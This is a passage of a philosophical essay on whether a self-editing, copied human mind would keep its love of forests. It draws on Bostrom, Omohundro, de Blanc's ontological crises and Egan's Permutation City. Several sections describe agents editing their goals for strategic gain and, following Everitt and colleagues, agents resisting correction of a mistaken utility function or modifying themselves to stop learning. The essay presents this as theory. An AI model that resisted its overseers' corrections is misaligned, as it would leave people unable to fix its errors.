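If Ruth wants forests only while she likes them, whether she should keep her love of them depends only on the effort it takes to maintain. If it took none, she would have no reason to keep it or remove it, but if it took any, she should let it go. If she objects that she would miss out on a lot of pleasure, then she also wants pleasure, and a source that takes less effort would do.

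Upkeep matters less to the other two Ruths. The one who wants forests to exist should keep her love of nature unless its upkeep exceeds 7 points, and the one who wants to be a lover of forests should keep hers unless its upkeep exceeds 10.

Many people who love nature probably want several of these things at once. Suppose that Ruth wants both pleasure and the existence of forests, and gives pleasure a share *w* of the total weight. Keeping her love of nature scores 8 whatever *w* is, and editing it scores 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), so she should edit it only if *w* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. But a mind that can edit itself doesn't have to make this choice, because Ruth could add a love of grey walls and keep her love of forests.

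Because of that possibility, the Ruth who wants forests to exist might not keep her taste for them. Her money helps the trees in Karelia, but her enjoyment does nothing for them. In ordinary people, enjoying forests and paying for them are hard to separate. A self-editor could delete the enjoyment, keep a firm resolve to pay, and use the computing power she saved to protect another hectare. By her own standard this would be an improvement, although she would then protect the forest only as an obligation.

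Goal-content integrity therefore protects a taste directly only if the taste is part of what the mind wants. This is true of the Ruth who wants to be someone who loves forests, and of someone who unconditionally wants to go on feeling awe among trees. That Ruth resembles the people Frankfurt described as not wanting to lose what they care about.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom listed four considerations that might lead an agent to change its final goals on purpose. If Ruth's love of forests became a burden, each could give her a reason to drop it, though some could also give her a reason to keep or strengthen it.

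One is how she looks to others. Suppose a group of copied minds share a power supply, and each promises to use no more than its share. They may not trust Ruth, because she would be tempted to sell some of the power to pay a forest warden. She could weaken her love of forests until she would keep the promise, and let the others inspect the result. Miller and colleagues argue that such an edit makes sense only if others can see at least part of what the agent wants, and if the agent expects the edit to serve its old goals better. So Ruth would have to think she could do more for forests by joining the group with a weaker love of them than by staying out with her love unchanged.

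The same considerations can favour adding to one's goals. If a man threatened to burn the forest unless Ruth paid him, she might make herself intensely hate giving in to threats, and show him that she had. He would then gain nothing by threatening her. This edit would help protect forests without changing her love of them.

Other people may also care what Ruth wants. Daniel might be tired of hearing about spruce, and if she cares enough about pleasing him, she could remove her love of nature. Or he might want her to keep it. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes how one person could give another a purpose by adopting a preference that the other do something in person. If Daniel gave himself a strong wish for Ruth to show him the woods as she sees them, no guidebook or machine could do it for her, and she would need to keep seeing them that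 way.

An agent may have final goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become one that acts from compassion. If Ruth wanted above all to become someone moved only by human suffering, she might remove her love of forests because it distracted her. If she wanted instead to be someone who loves forests, that would also be a goal about her own goals, but it would lead her to refuse the edit.

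Bostrom's last consideration is the resources needed to store a goal and work out what it requires. Suppose that storing Ruth's love of forests uses resources worth 2 points, and that the love would be worth 7 points if she ever again had a chance to protect a forest. She should delete it if that chance is 10%, because it is then worth only 0.7 points on average, but keep it if the chance is 50%, because it is then worth 3.5. Omohundro thought this would rarely matter. It might matter more for a copied human, whose love of forests presumably draws on thousands of memories.

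Poverty can have a similar effect. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. Suppose Ruth can no longer pay for the computers that run her, and a furniture company offers her a large sum to replace her love of forests with a love of its pine tables. If she refuses, she will soon stop running and the forest will lose her support anyway. Her love of forests therefore gives her a reason to accept the offer, provided she can give half of the money to the forest's wardens before the edit.

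A series of such bargains can end badly. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, each agreeing to care equally about both products. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Given their new, mixed goals, giving in looks better than fighting. The machine that began by wanting only paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them, although each change seemed worthwhile at the time. In the same way, Ruth could start with a sensible compromise with the loggers and end up campaigning for clear-felling.

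To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent should refuse any later edit that would be worse when judged by an earlier set of its goals. Ruth could build this rule into her first compromise. But the loggers would then know that her old love of forests could still block later edits, and they might trust her new sympathy for them less.

### Minds less tidy than the theory

All this assumes that a mind has a utility function to protect. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose Ruth is choosing a weekend trip, and she prefers a spruce forest to a birch forest, a birch forest to a lake, and a lake to a spruce forest. If she will pay a dollar each time to swap for a trip she prefers, a travel agent can charge her three dollars and leave her with the trip she started with. A mind that can inspect itself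 would have a reason to remove this inconsistency.

Bostrom was less sure that this reason is strong. An agent that never meets such a travel agent loses little by being inconsistent, and removing the inconsistency takes effort. He also noted that people's goals can conflict, and that some people might want to edit theirs to reduce the conflict. Ruth may love both wildness and a well-kept path with a bench at the end. Making her consistent could mean dropping either love, and goal-content integrity doesn't determine which, since both are among her present goals.

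People also seem content to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this is often because they don't know exactly what their goals are, so when a goal appears to change, they may be learning what it already was. But he says people sometimes knowingly change the goals themselves. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't much like children now.

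Values could drift far over a very long life. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes certain present-day values as mostly adaptations to recent conditions. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people in a far richer future would hold values much like those of a present-day academic. A love of empty forest might be among the values lost, given how many seventeenth-century writers found mountains ugly.

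But changes in human tastes are only weak evidence about minds that can edit themselves. Most people can't reliably stop their tastes from changing, so their failure to do so doesn't show that they are happy about it. The cellist does what she can to protect her love of quartets, but Ruth could edit herself so that hers didn't change.

But a lock would also keep out tastes she might be glad to acquire. Everitt and colleagues mention a related problem with realistic agents. If designers build an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what is valuable, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. People acquire many of the tastes they treasure because their earlier tastes changed. A twelve-year-old Ruth who thought the valley ugly could have made that opinion permanent, and so could any student who was bored by her first symphony.

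Bostrom warns that a person's goals and values could easily become corrupted when her brain is copied into software, or later while the software runs. Suppose Ruth used to love old forests, with their dead wood and fungi, but an error in the copying left her loving anything tall and green. Goal-content integrity would then give her a reason to resist engineers who offered to repair the error, since the repaired Ruth would do less for tall green plantations. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, which will resist correction even when their first utility function was a mistake. Ruth would accept the repair if she also wanted to love what she had loved before the copying, but the error might have damaged that wish too.

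Present AI systems also fit the theory loosely. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a set of 4,335 tasks in which an AI agent has to choose between conflicting values, includes a comparison of four widely used models. It reports that the same model showed strikingly different priorities when it answered multiple-choice questions and when it acted as an agent on matching tasks. This makes it hard to say which priorities such a model would preserve if it could, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model would reason about keeping them. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), researchers still debate whether current systems are agents at all, and *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) stresses that developers specify an AI system's values, whereas people's values grow out of experience. None of this shows that any AI system has tastes, or that human tastes are fixed or changeable. A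 model that spared a forest in one of these tasks might be following a rule without enjoying or admiring forests.

### What would still count as a forest?

Ruth could also lose her love of nature without any edit to her preferences, if she came to see the world in a way that no longer included "nature". De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem for artificial agents. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal is the same, but it can no longer tell which situations would satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

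He proposed to solve it by translation. Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one, and *U* the agent's utility function on *O*₀. The agent looks for a map *φ* that takes each state in *O*₁ to the state, or mixture of states, in *O*₀ that it most resembles. It can then score a new state by applying *U* to its translation. To choose *φ*, de Blanc looked for maps in both directions that would make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible.

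De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five squares. His program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and treated the new middle square as a roughly equal mix of the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

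Ruth's case could be harder. Suppose she has always divided woods into wild forest, worth 10 to her, and plantations, worth 4. She then learns that people burned, farmed and replanted her forest in Karelia many times before the present trees grew. It now fits neither category. If she treats it as half wild, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If she treats it as one tenth wild, it is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, hardly more than a plantation, and she may stop paying. Either way, she could honestly say that she loves wild forests as much as ever.

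De Blanc presented his method as a first attempt. It works only for simple models with a limited number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The method matches states by how they behave and what the agent perceives in them, and ignores their labels. If a real forest and a perfect replica looked the same and responded the same way to everything Ruth did, the method could not distinguish them. So it could lose a wild place's history, which Elliot thought made the place valuable, unless that history left a trace Ruth could detect.

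De Blanc noted that people face such crises too, and thought researchers should find out how people resolve them. Someone who comes to think of cities as no less natural than beaver dams might conclude that she loves everything, or that nature never existed. More likely, she will find that she loved old trees and silence all along, and that "nature" was a convenient word for them. Bostrom mentions that an agent may rewrite its goals to carry them over into a new ontology. Goal-content integrity gives Ruth a reason to translate her goals faithfully, but no way to determine which translation is faithful.

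### Solved worlds and table legs

The case for keeping a love of forests has depended largely on forests needing people. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a future in which they might not. In that future, machines do all useful work better than people can, and human nature is fully malleable. Bostrom defends such extreme cases as a "philosophical particle accelerator" for studying what our values consist of (quoted in Hammerton's review of the book, *Deep Utopia*, 2024).

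The experiment separates the four versions of Ruth quite well. If machines will look after Karelia for ever, the Ruth who wants forests to exist no longer needs to protect them, so she can edit out her love of them or keep it, as she pleases. But the Ruth who wants to be someone who loves forests has as much reason to keep that love as before.

Bostrom thinks that tastes might even matter more in such a world. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, he compares aesthetic reasons, and others such as honouring a tradition, to stars that people can't see by day because the sun is too bright. While there is pain to relieve and rent to pay, these "quiet" values get little attention. Once those needs are gone, he thinks it would be appropriate to give these values more weight. This assumes that people with fully malleable minds would choose to become more sensitive to quiet values, when they could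 just as easily choose to become insensitive to them.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts the world would ever be so free of conflict. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that if some minds can copy themselves, the ones that do so most will multiply until they run short of resources, however advanced the technology. If one mind wants to turn a mountain into candy, thousands of others will have different plans for it. If he is right, a forest on a crowded planet would need defenders more than ever, and the Ruth who wants forests to exist would have a strong reason to remain one. Her love would also be harder to keep, since she would be competing for land and power with minds that don't spend resources on such tastes.

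In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character named Peer lives as if he wanted to be absorbed in something and didn't care what. He is a copied human who has given control of his passions to his "exoself", a program that supervises his mind and gives him new vocations at random intervals. In one scene, he is making table legs on a lathe. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was devoted to higher mathematics, and before that he wrote more than 300 comic operas. He also spent 67 years studying the human brain. Each pursuit delighted him while it lasted, and he doesn't seem to miss any of them.

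The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who quotes the scene in *Complex Novelty*, finds it horrifying. He objects that the last table leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones didn't, and that a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. The objection is fair when applied to table legs, but it would also count against many loves that people think worth having. Ruth's thousandth walk in a spruce wood may teach her nothing either. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly asked for some respect for the plain pleasure of doing things that have no educational value.

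Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* compares Shakespeare, whose interest a person might exhaust after a few decades of study, with tea, which might be as good at the 162,330th cup, drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, as at any before it. A love of forests includes both kinds of pleasure. Ruth could eventually learn every bird and lichen in her simulated woods and lose the pleasure of discovering them, but she might still enjoy the quiet and the green light. A very long life would then leave her with a simpler love of forests than she had at thirty, without any edit to her mind.

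If Peer has a problem, it is more how he came to want table legs than how dull they are. His exoself could have given him a passion for spruce woods instead. He would have loved them for their own sake, walked in them every day and perhaps planted as many trees as he made table legs. At the next random change, he would have left the woods for comic opera and stopped watering the seedlings. If he had wanted the trees to live whether or not he went on caring, he would have had a reason to switch off the exoself before it chose again.
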